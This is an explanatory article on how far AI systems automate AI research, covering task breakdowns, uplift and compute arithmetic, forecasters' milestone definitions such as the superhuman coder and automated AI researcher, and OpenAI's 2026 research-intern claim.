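# Milestones for AI that does AI research, from superhuman coder to full automation

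## What does AI research consist of, and what would automating it mean?

AI research and development, or AI R&D, is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems better. At companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable ("frontier") models, it includes choosing which ideas to try, writing code, running experiments, interpreting the results and training new models. Until a few years ago people did nearly all of this work, but AI systems now do a growing share. Some forecasters and companies have begun to track progress in AI by how much of the work AI can do, starting with programming, then the tasks of a junior researcher, and eventually the whole job.

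"Automation" has a broad meaning here. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, uses the word for any use of AI that speeds up AI R&D. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any use of AI to carry out part of the research process, from suggesting hypotheses to running whole teams of artificial researchers. By either definition, automation has already begun. According to CSET's report, some observers expect it to lead to fully automated research and a rapid rise in AI capabilities, while others see it as one more software tool.

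### One idea's path through a laboratory

Economists usually study automation by splitting jobs into tasks. In the United States they rely on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 occupations, but its closest match for a frontier AI researcher lists tasks as broad as developing "solutions involving computer hardware and software". *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, proposes a more detailed list of more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

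In an invented but ordinary example, a researcher suspects that a language model would learn more if its best training text came late in training instead of being mixed evenly with the rest.

A laboratory has more ideas than chips to test them on, so a team lead has to decide whether this idea deserves attention over dozens of others. A coding agent, which is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input, can search old experiments for something similar and estimate the cost. It can also forecast results. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on standard tests, in some cases more accurately than human experts. People still mostly make the choice themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which sorts the company's own use of agents into Epoch AI's phases, found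 that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. That measure probably understates any planning the agents do, since even an important decision takes few words.

The design phase turns the hunch into a specification for comparing two small models that differ only in the order of their data, with a set of scores that will settle the question. An agent can draft all of this and suggest controls the researcher forgot. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a safety project in which people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and agents then designed every experiment.

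Building comes next, and agents write most of the code. They write the code that reorders the data, assemble the data set and program the test that will score the finished models. The researcher describes what the code should do and then reads it, which also takes time. As agents produced more code at Anthropic, the company found that human review had become a new bottleneck.

Then the two models have to train, perhaps for several days on hundreds of chips. Somebody must watch for hardware failures and training that goes off course, and restart whatever breaks. An agent can get a stalled run going again quickly, but it still has to wait for the run to finish. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude, the company's AI model, access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the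 crash to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two to three days.

Suppose the model that received its best data late in training scores slightly higher. The gain could be due to chance or to test questions that leaked into the late data, and it might vanish in a larger model. An agent can plot the results, look for patterns across runs and repeat the comparison with different random starting points. The researcher decides what to believe and whether the finding justifies a test with ten times the computing power.

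Communicating a result means writing it up and persuading the team that trains the company's main model. An agent can draft the memo. Epoch AI notes that fully automated research might not need these memos, because AI systems may share results in other ways, so a list of tasks modeled on human work can include some that nobody will need to automate. The company's AI improves only once the team agrees and the idea goes into a core training run. OpenAI observes that a failure at any step can hold up the whole loop, and that people there still decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

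Epoch AI also rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction, and at 4, it completes most of the task from a general request. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments, which it describes as quite subjective.

Deciding and analyzing both involve what researchers call taste, which is skill at choosing worthwhile questions and experiments and judging what the results mean. Anthropic considers taste a human advantage for now, but people disagree about whether it will remain one and how much it matters. If choosing the right problem is what drives progress, an AI without taste is little more than a fast assistant. Anthropic replies that ideas as significant as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes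 from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

Time horizon is a common measure of AI agents that applies across the phases. It is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, often 50%, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute software tasks in March 2024, and that Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour tasks two years later. The newer model may finish a twelve-hour task much sooner than a human would. Epoch AI objects that the underlying tests leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion of success.

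### What goes into AI progress

The late-data experiment used a researcher's labor and computing power (compute). *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the two as dependent on each other, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and chips sit idle unless researchers have good experiments to run. More of one helps only as far as the supply of the other allows.

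AI companies use compute both to test ideas and to train the large models they release. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* identifies a limit on progress in each. A fixed stock of chips restricts how many experiments can run at once, and training a new generation of model can take months. Neither limit is rigid, because better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, and may continue to do so.

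Data is the remaining input. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) treats data, like chips, as something AI assistance does not directly supply. That seems too strict, given that Chan and colleagues describe AI-generated data as increasingly important to the research process. Data is also hard to separate from ideas. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

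Forecasters often combine hardware and ideas into a single number called effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company trains its new model with four times as much computation as the last one, and its improved methods need only a third as much computation for the same result, effective compute has grown twelvefold. The late-data idea would count as a better algorithm, although it changes only the order of the text. Forecasters have relied on this conversion for years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes its use in a 2020 report that estimated when AI would match human abilities.

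A single multiplier may be too simple, however. According to Epoch AI, much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of innovations whose benefits grow with scale. In that case, a laboratory that could not enlarge its training runs would miss part of the benefit, no matter how many good ideas its researchers or agents had.

### Share of tasks, uplift and acceleration

AI could do 90% of the research without making progress ten times faster, or even twice as fast, because the share of tasks that AI does, the uplift it gives researchers and the acceleration of AI progress are different quantities. The economist Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how they are connected for research of any kind. In that model, AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at those tasks and how strong the bottlenecks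 around them are.

Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful output of human researchers or engineers. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* describes a fivefold acceleration of labor as worth as much to a company as having its employees run five times faster. Used alone, "acceleration" means the factor by which AI progress as a whole is faster than in some earlier period.

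Suppose a research project consists of twenty tasks and takes one person 40 hours. AI takes over the eighteen more routine tasks, which make up 90% of the tasks and used to take 30 of the 40 hours. The researcher still spends 10 hours on the other two, choosing the experiment and judging the result, and now spends another 5 instructing the agents and checking their work. A project now takes 15 hours of human time, so the researcher can complete about 2.7 times as many projects as before, an uplift of 2.7.

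The extra projects still need compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If the company's compute for experiments stays the same, an uplift of 2.7 makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2.7^0.55). Even if the agents needed no instruction or checking, the uplift would reach only 4, and progress would be about 2.1 times as fast.

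In this example, uplift cannot exceed 4 while people still do the last two tasks, however good the agents become at the other eighteen. This follows from Amdahl's law, a principle in computer engineering that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Once AI also does those two tasks and nobody needs to check its work, the supply of research labor no longer depends on human hours. It depends on how many copies of the AI the company has enough compute to run around the clock. This is why forecasters pay so much attention to the step from nearly full to full automation.

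The invented project is too rigid because it fixes the proportions of its twenty tasks, whereas real researchers do more of whatever becomes easier. Kwa (2026) examined the case of Anthropic, whose staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half of a researcher's time and each unit of code had still required as much other work as before, code output could only have doubled. So researchers must have changed how they work, for instance by trying things in code that they would once have thought through first. Under a standard economic model, the eightfold rise in code implies an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which it may not be. Greenblatt's formula converts that uplift into progress 1.8 times as fast.

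An uplift figure is hard to interpret without knowing what work it covers and what the comparison is. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks uplift in coding alone, which can be much larger than uplift in research. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that adjusts an already trained model. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned each participant to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Both groups used AI, so this figure measures the gain from a better model, not the gain over working without AI.

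AI progress can accelerate without AI being the cause. By Greenblatt's formula, a company that triples its compute for experiments gets about 1.6 times the progress with no help from AI. Anthropic's safety policy accounts for this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy's threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and that the doubling must plausibly be due to AI. Linch points out that doubled progress implies much more than doubled research speed. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling progress with compute fixed takes an uplift of about 3.5.

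### From Good's argument to the milestones

The idea that AI could do AI research dates back to at least 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published that year, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the paper with the idea later called the technological singularity.

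Good's machine excels at everything, but the argument depends only on its ability to design AI. A system that designed AI better than people do would start the same sequence, if anything would, even if it were bad at law and poetry. Milestones for AI research therefore cover only that ability.

This sequence, in which AI systems design and build better successors that then do the same, is now called recursive self-improvement (RSI). Writers use the term inconsistently. Anthropic reserves it for an AI that develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in 2026 that this had not happened. Linch considers the present process, which is still partly human, to be the early-to-middle stages of RSI.

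Good's argument doesn't address whether the process would accelerate. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Any link can be weak. Scarce compute may limit how much extra labor adds to the total effort, and extra effort improves AI less as researchers use up the easy discoveries. An explosion in Good's sense requires the loop as a whole to be strong enough that each round of improvement comes faster than the last.

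Forecasters and companies have named several points along the way:

- A superhuman coder, a milestone from *AI 2027*, does the coding in AI research far faster and in far greater numbers than a company's best engineer.
- An automated coder is AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- An automated research intern, OpenAI's goal for September 2026, carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.
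- An automated AI researcher, OpenAI's goal for March 2028, would advance AI research under human supervision, including research on how to make AI systems act as people intend.
- A superhuman AI researcher marks roughly the point at which, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put it, a company would choose to rely on AI researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
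- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, inside AI research and outside it.

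## How do forecasters define a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher?

The superhuman coder milestone comes from *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development published in April 2025 with several research supplements. *AI 2027* split its forecast at the point where AI takes over the coding in AI research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when AI would reach that point, and *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimated how fast it would then advance to superintelligence. The forecasters have since changed the definitions but kept some of the names, so "superhuman AI researcher" meant a more capable system in April 2025 than it does now.

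### The ladder of April 2025

The supplements define four milestones, each by comparison with people:

| Milestone | Human comparison | Speed, copies and compute |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | The company's best engineer, at the coding tasks in AI research | 30 times as fast, with 30 agents for every human research engineer, on 5% of the company's compute |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The best human AI researcher, at the whole job | As for the SC |
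| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | As far above the best researcher as twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best | As for the SC |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | As far above the best professional as twice the gap between the median professional and the best, at every cognitive task | No separate figures |

A superhuman coder (SC) needs enough range to match, on average, top coders with different specialties, and a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) needs the same range compared with researchers. An agent that excelled only at making chips run efficiently would not qualify.

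In the SIAR definition, "twice the gap" refers to ratios. If a company's best researcher is ten times as good as its median researcher, an SIAR would be 100 times (ten times ten) as good as the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland apply this to skill at the cognitive tasks of research, and leave aside how much a shortage of compute would limit the AI's output.

### The superhuman coder in numbers

A company with 200 research engineers has a superhuman coder if it can run 30 × 200 = 6,000 agents on 5% of its compute, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast, on average, as its best engineer. A job that would take that engineer a 40-hour week must take an agent 80 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic specify that the agent need not write or "think" 30 times as fast as a person, so it could also save time by making fewer false starts.

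Those 6,000 agents would write as much code as 180,000 copies of the best engineer if the work divided perfectly, but real projects do not divide that way. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the coding part of research would go about 100 times as fast, but that research as a whole would speed up far less, because people would still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results.

The 5% limit makes the milestone depend on the company's chips and headcount as well as the AI. Suppose a company has 200 research engineers, so it needs 6,000 agents, and each agent needs two chips. If the company owns 100,000 chips, 5% of them can run only 2,500 agents. If it buys another 200,000 chips, it can run 7,500, and the same model now counts as a superhuman coder. If it then hires another 200 engineers, it needs 12,000 agents and no longer has enough chips. The two supplements also count different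 people. *Timelines Forecast* multiplies the number of research engineers by 30, while *Takeoff Forecast* multiplies the number of human researchers. A company with 200 research engineers among 500 researchers would need 6,000 agents by the first count and 15,000 by the second.

Lifland and Jurkovic expected that meeting the speed and copy requirements would take extra time. Lifland's median estimate was that getting there from an AI that could do the work at human cost and speed would take a further 6.9 months of progress at the 2024 pace, with an 80% range of 1 to 48 months.

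### Coding without choosing the experiments

The superhuman coder's job includes implementing experiments but excludes coming up with ideas and setting priorities. Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into experiment selection, which includes interpreting results, and experiment implementation, which covers coding, running and monitoring. In the earlier example of moving a model's best training text to the end of training, a superhuman coder would write the code, start both training runs and monitor them. It would not need to come up with the idea, choose it over dozens of others, or decide whether a slightly higher score meant anything.

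They expected implementation to come first because coding data is plentiful and it is easier to check whether a program works than whether an experiment was worth running. In their main scenario, elite human scientists direct large teams of agents that carry out their research plans.

The definition sets a minimum for what an SC can do, and the forecasters expected the first one to exceed that minimum. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed it would have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a frontier company. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that it would already be a superhuman AI researcher, since coding might be the last skill AI acquires. An SAR cannot arrive before an SC, because coding is part of AI research.

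Even without experiment selection, the coding is much harder than in a typical benchmark. According to Lifland and Jurkovic, an AI that had mastered a set of self-contained research engineering problems would still need to be able to change more than 20,000 lines in codebases of more than 500,000, work from a vague description without ready-made tests, and manage interdependent projects, such as a training pipeline and the analysis of its output. Some of this requires judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland's examples of coding tasks that are hard to score include writing clean, secure code that does what the scientist in charge intended.

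### From superhuman coder to automated coder

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) made the automated coder (AC) its main coding milestone. The group explains this choice in a brief footnote, describing the AC as having a weaker efficiency requirement than the superhuman coder (SC).

The design of the new model suggests a fuller reason for the change. It divides the route to superintelligence into three stages, and the first ends when AI can replace a company's entire coding staff, which doesn't require it to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer. In the model, further gains in coding also matter less and less, because the company runs short of compute for experiments. The old thresholds of 30 would have delayed the milestone until the AI reached a level of efficiency with no special importance in the model.

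In the model, an automated coder (AC) working alone on 5% of the company's compute is as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses the simpler test of whether the company would rather lose its engineers than its AI.

For the company with 200 engineers, 400 agents that each did half as much as an average engineer would be enough, if together they could do every kind of coding task the company needs. The same agents would not meet the SC definition, because they would be too slow, too few and not skilled enough. An AI that did 99% of the tasks almost instantly but could never do the rest would meet neither definition, because the company would still need engineers to finish its software.

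The preference test compares AI alone with people alone, although any real company has both. Suppose a project would take a team without AI 100 hours of coding. Agents can do 95 hours' worth in almost no time, but they need 100 hours of repeated attempts to do the remaining 5 hours' worth. If the engineers do that part, the project takes 5 hours, a coding uplift of 20. If the company fires the engineers, the project takes 100 hours, the same as if it had kept them and given up AI. The agents therefore barely qualify as an AC, even though firing the engineers would make coding twenty times slower than using both.

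According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo also expects an uplift of about 20 when the AC arrives. The full model gives a median of 32, which its authors think is a little too high. Even a company that would rather lose its engineers than its AI may therefore have good reason to keep both. The AI Futures Project's short description of the milestone, "full automation of coding", could mislead readers about how many engineers would still have useful work.

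### The current definitions of SAR, SIAR and TED-AI

In the same revision, the AI Futures Project dropped the speed and copy requirements for a superhuman AI researcher. Using 1% of the company's compute, the AI must now match the research taste the company would have if all its researchers were human and as skilled as its best one. It must also qualify as an automated coder using 5% of the compute. The project allows more compute for coding because AI companies now spend more human labor on coding than on choosing experiments.

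For a company with 100 researchers, the April 2025 definition required 3,000 AI researchers, each 30 times as fast as the best human. An AI can now qualify by matching 100 people of the best researcher's ability, working at human speed. This is still superhuman in the sense that no real research staff consists entirely of people as good as its best member. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues described the milestone in terms of what a company would prefer, and compared the AI with the best researchers in the world instead of the company's own best. They presented this as roughly equivalent, but it is a stricter standard for a company whose researchers are weaker than the world's best.

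The AI Futures Project still places an SIAR above the best researcher by twice the distance between the median and the best, but it now measures that distance in standard deviations. It imagines an endless supply of researchers like the company's own and calculates where the AI would rank among them. If the company's best researcher is one in a thousand, that person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. An SIAR would be about 9.3 standard deviations above the median, a level that roughly one such researcher in 10^20 would reach, so nobody can check the formula against people of that ability.

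TED-AI is compared with top experts in virtually all cognitive tasks, not just AI research. In the December 2025 model's more specific definition, the AI would be given to the present-day world with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It must then be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It doesn't have to do them all at once, since that might take more chips than exist, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI-relevant compute. If there were 40 million remote jobs, the AI would need to be able to do 38 million of them and fill any 3.8 million of those at a time.

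This excludes jobs that require physical presence and the 5% of remote jobs that are hardest to automate. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues summarized TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which drops the 5% exception and adds office jobs that people cannot do remotely.

ASI now has to do the same 95% of remote jobs and beat the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. The "median professional" is hypothetical and means the median person if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, had trained for the job. Without that adjustment, the standard would depend on who works in each field. In a small profession full of excellent people, the median would be close to the best, so an AI would need only a small lead to count as superintelligent.

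The AI Futures Project calls its conversion from AI research ability to general ability very rough. The model mainly tracks coding and research taste, so it provides much less basis for estimating when TED-AI will arrive than when an AC will.

### Could a company observe its own preference?

A company would probably never learn directly that it had an automated coder, because it would never have to choose between its engineers and its AI. Layoffs would not show whether it had one. A company might dismiss half its engineers because the rest could do the work with AI, even though it would rather give up AI than lose all of them. A company with an automated coder might dismiss nobody, since its engineers could still be doing the hardest 5% of the work.

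Managers asked which they would give up would be guessing, since they have never faced that situation. The AI Futures Project itself cites a METR study in which people systematically overestimated how much AI was helping them.

Researchers could take AI away from some teams and compare the results, but developers may be reluctant to take part. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that METR measured a coding uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2 in one study, but thought the result was too low because people who expected AI to be useful were less likely to participate. An experiment on an entire company would be much harder to arrange.

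The human side of the comparison also changes over time. As engineers write less code and take over more code written by agents, they find it harder to work without AI, even if the AI does not improve. A company might then prefer its AI partly because its engineers are out of practice. The AI Futures Project's more exact definition avoids this problem by imagining the future AI in a present-day company, but that makes the comparison entirely hypothetical. The SAR comparison is already hypothetical, because no company has a research staff made up only of people as good as its best researchers.

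Forecasters therefore use measurable substitutes to estimate when the AC will arrive. They originally used METR's time horizon for coding, but nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an AC, and Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite value does. In April 2025, Lifland's median estimate of the horizon an SC would need, before accounting for the speed and cost requirements, was 10 years, while Jurkovic's was a month and a half. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought an AC would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Such a revision may be sensible, but it can change the forecast date even when the measured trend stays the same.

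Revenue is another substitute. Forecasters who use it have to guess how much the leading company will earn when the AC arrives, and revenue also depends on profit margins and the share of its compute the company devotes to serving customers.

The August 2026 update prefers coding uplift because there is less uncertainty about the value that corresponds to an AC, but uplift cannot identify an AC by itself. In the 100-hour example, if the agents needed 200 hours for the hard part instead of 100, the company would rather keep its engineers than its AI, yet uplift with both would still be 20. Estimates of current uplift also differ. Kokotajlo put it at 2 in August 2026, while a survey of Anthropic's staff that April gave an average of 4.

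The superhuman coder definition was easier to check. With a company's cooperation, an auditor could count the agents that run on 5% of its chips and time them against its best engineer, although this would be slow for projects that take a person months. The AC definition addresses a more important question, whether the company can do without human coders, but it relies on a comparison that nobody can run. Lifland and Jurkovic also counted a milestone as reached once the leading company had the system internally, so outsiders might learn of it only later, if at all.

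### How much work does "AI researcher" cover?

The software engineer Steve Newman read the AI 2027 milestones more narrowly than their authors intended. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he took "superhuman AI researcher" (SAR) to mean an AI that is superhuman at what people with that job title do, and argued that the work outside that job would then hold back progress. Ryan Greenblatt, who is not one of the scenario's authors, replied in the comments that an SAR would have to outperform humans at "basically everything except vision". Greenblatt later softened this, saying an SAR would probably need to be better than the best human experts at the central parts of AI research and competitive with them at basically everything else.

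Newman had not guessed that "superhuman AI researcher" was meant to describe a system that excels at every activity involved in producing better models. He called it a very bad term for such a system because it suggests something much narrower. He thought even readers who knew the broad definition would have trouble keeping it in mind, and he suspected that he had switched between meanings himself. He asked whether the work that someone with a doctorate in machine learning typically does makes up 95% of these activities, 50% or less. He also wanted a clearer explanation of what "superhuman coder" covers.

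Lifland agreed that the request for more detail was fair. Newman quotes him in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* as saying that the milestones should cover everything that researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to make AI better at AI research. He was inclined to leave out work that other people do. The main example he could think of was data collection, which he wanted to treat separately. He admitted he had not put much effort into drawing this boundary, which he considered less important than Newman did. He expected AI to improve fairly evenly across skills, and considered research taste both the key skill and one that carries over between fields.

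Newman was not fully satisfied, pointing out that besides designing and running experiments, companies create tests, assemble data sets, hire people to produce and check data, and build simulated environments for training. Work on a model's medical abilities, for instance, might require medical experts. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a newsletter essay on the scenario, also called for more detail on the specific activities that make up AI R&D. Epoch AI's 2026 list of more than sixty research tasks provides some of that detail.

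Greenblatt argued that expertise outside machine learning and software engineering is almost never important for building more capable AI, unless it is expertise an AI could quickly learn on the job. He allowed a possible exception for getting data from people. Newman asked whether a superhuman AI researcher would need to be a superhuman creative writer to improve a model's creative writing. Greenblatt answered that human researchers already do this without being great writers themselves. His answer is persuasive that a researcher need not excel at a subject to improve a model at it, but it does not show that a company could do without people to produce and judge the data.

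The December 2025 revision still leaves unclear what an SAR must be able to do. Under its short definition, an SAR can fully automate AI R&D and make all human researchers obsolete, but the detailed version tests only research taste and coding. An AI could pass the detailed test without meeting the short definition if some necessary work, such as recruiting specialists to judge a model's answers, falls into neither category.

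Lifland argued that the SAR would have broad abilities because of how AI would become superhuman at research. An AI that could pursue long projects in many different situations would have planning and self-management skills that transfer to other fields, he said, and if it also learned from limited data better than humans do, it could quickly pick up whatever specialist knowledge it lacked. He conceded that the supplement did not justify this thoroughly. He made a similar argument about coding. A program that takes months to write often has vague goals and no easy way to check the intermediate steps, so an AI that could write it would probably be good at other loosely defined work as well. Newman concluded that, on this reading, even a superhuman coder would be close to artificial general intelligence.

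The broad definition led Newman to withdraw his objection that neglected tasks would slow progress after each milestone, since an AI that reaches the milestone can by definition do those tasks. But he thought he might now expect the milestones to take longer to reach, because people would have to build something superhuman at nearly everything without a superhuman AI researcher to help them. A forecaster who combines an early date based on the narrow definition with a large acceleration based on the broad one would be too optimistic about both.

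The writer Zvi Mowshowitz still used the narrow reading in *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), describing an SAR as AI that can "narrowly take over AI research" and TED-AI as AI that could automate all white-collar work. He expects TED-AI to follow quickly because a company could use an SAR to build it. If Lifland is right about how skills transfer, an AI good enough to replace the researchers would already be close to expert level in most other fields, so much less would remain to build.

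## What did OpenAI promise for 2026 and 2028, and was the first target met?

In October 2025, OpenAI set itself two targets, an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, it announced that it had the intern. The claim is probably true by the definition OpenAI gave that day. But that definition specifies no success rate and no limit on human help, so the target would have been easy to meet.

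### The livestream of October 2025

OpenAI announced the targets on October 28, 2025, in a livestream about its new corporate structure and plans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both spoke cautiously, according to the transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025).

Pachocki measured progress by time horizon, which he put at about five hours for the models of the time. He said OpenAI was planning for "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026, which would use a lot of compute and "meaningfully accelerate our researchers". By March 2028 it hoped to have a system "capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", and he also spoke of a "fully automated AI researcher". He said OpenAI used these dates for internal planning and might be quite wrong about them.

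Altman then repeated both targets in looser terms. He said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "like a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. "We have set goals and missed them miserably before," he added. In a summary on X, he wrote that OpenAI might "totally fail" but that the public had an interest in knowing its goals, as reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

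Later in the livestream, a viewer asked when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Pachocki didn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment. He said that winning at chess and Go, using natural language and solving math problems had each once looked like an obvious milestone on the way to AGI, but he now took them as rough signs of how many years remained. Altman added that people use "AGI" to mean too many things. He thought it more useful to define an automated AI researcher and set a date for it than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone.

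Altman has a point, because a company can miss a dated goal, whereas people who disagree about what AGI means will also disagree about whether it is late. But a date is only useful if people can tell whether the system has arrived, and neither man said how to tell. The Information described the targets as a "very specific prediction", though the dates were much more specific than the descriptions of the systems.

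### What counts as an intern?

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements", defining an intern as a system that works "under human direction" on "well-defined" tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

"Well-defined" means somebody has already done much of the thinking. In the late-data experiment described earlier, the intern would get a finished plan for comparing the two small models. Like a superhuman coder, the intern would not need to come up with the idea or judge the result.

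The definition's phrase "under human direction" covers a researcher who gives one instruction and comes back three days later. It also covers one who corrects the agent every hour, although the first researcher saves far more time.

The "few days" are days of human work, so an agent might need only an hour. OpenAI didn't specify what share of such tasks the intern must complete, so the definition, read literally, could cover an agent that finishes one in ten.

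In October 2025 Pachocki described the interns as accelerating OpenAI's researchers. The later definition describes only their tasks, so an agent could meet it and still produce work that takes so long to check that researchers gain little. OpenAI wrote in September that its data were consistent with the impression of many of its staff that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

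OpenAI's new wording had precedents, however. In March, Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, had already described the intern as handling tasks that would take a person a few days. The next month, in the podcast interview *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026), the host asked Pachocki how he would know when OpenAI had an intern. Pachocki didn't name a test, but he said that an intern would need more specific tasks than a full researcher and would work alone for less time. For instance, it might be given a particular idea for improving a model or for running an evaluation differently.

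So the kind of task and its rough length were public about six months before the deadline. None of these statements included a success rate, a set of test tasks or a limit on human help, and OpenAI didn't add any of them to the definition in September.

OpenAI may once have set a stricter condition for the intern. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported in 2025 that Pachocki wanted to prove it could handle "end-to-end work packages" and reliably propose follow-on experiments. The livestream transcript contains no such statement, so it is unclear whether OpenAI ever adopted this condition. If it did, it later dropped the requirement to propose experiments, since a system can carry out well-defined tasks without suggesting the next one.

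Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, used a different comparison in July 2026, telling The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks. This resembles the preference test for an automated coder. It is also stricter in one respect, because the AI must be better than a human intern.

### Spending, running time and experiments

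Most of the evidence in OpenAI's announcement is about how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these amounts from the prices it charges outside customers, not from its own costs. It also counted everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

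Median daily spending rose suddenly. According to the programmer Simon Willison's reading of OpenAI's chart, it was close to zero through February, reached about $150 in June, stayed near that level into July and then climbed to roughly $600 by late August (Willison, 2026). His best guess was that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, price could explain part of the jump, because a more expensive model raises spending even if researchers give it the same work. The figures are good evidence that researchers find agents worth using but poor evidence of what they get in return, since an agent that needs four attempts costs more than one that succeeds on the first.

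The most widely reported number was 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labor. OpenAI was measuring how long its agents ran, not how much they produced. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts the figure into 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human workday. Ten agents running for about two and a half hours each would reach that total, whether or not their work was useful. The figure therefore doesn't support Kahn's (2026) reading, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that agents produce more than three days of research output for each day that people work.

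Running time can also understate what agents contribute. If an agent takes two hours to find a fault that would have taken a person two days, it adds only a quarter of an agent-workday to the total. The change in running time over time is more informative than the amount at any one point. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked, and by mid-August they ran for three times as many.

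Researchers were also running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI noted that its compute had also grown significantly. That could have let researchers run more experiments even without agents. The count also doesn't measure how large the experiments were or whether anyone learned anything from them.

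OpenAI's data on its agents' work fit the description of an intern. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of every kind of research activity, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal share of their output.

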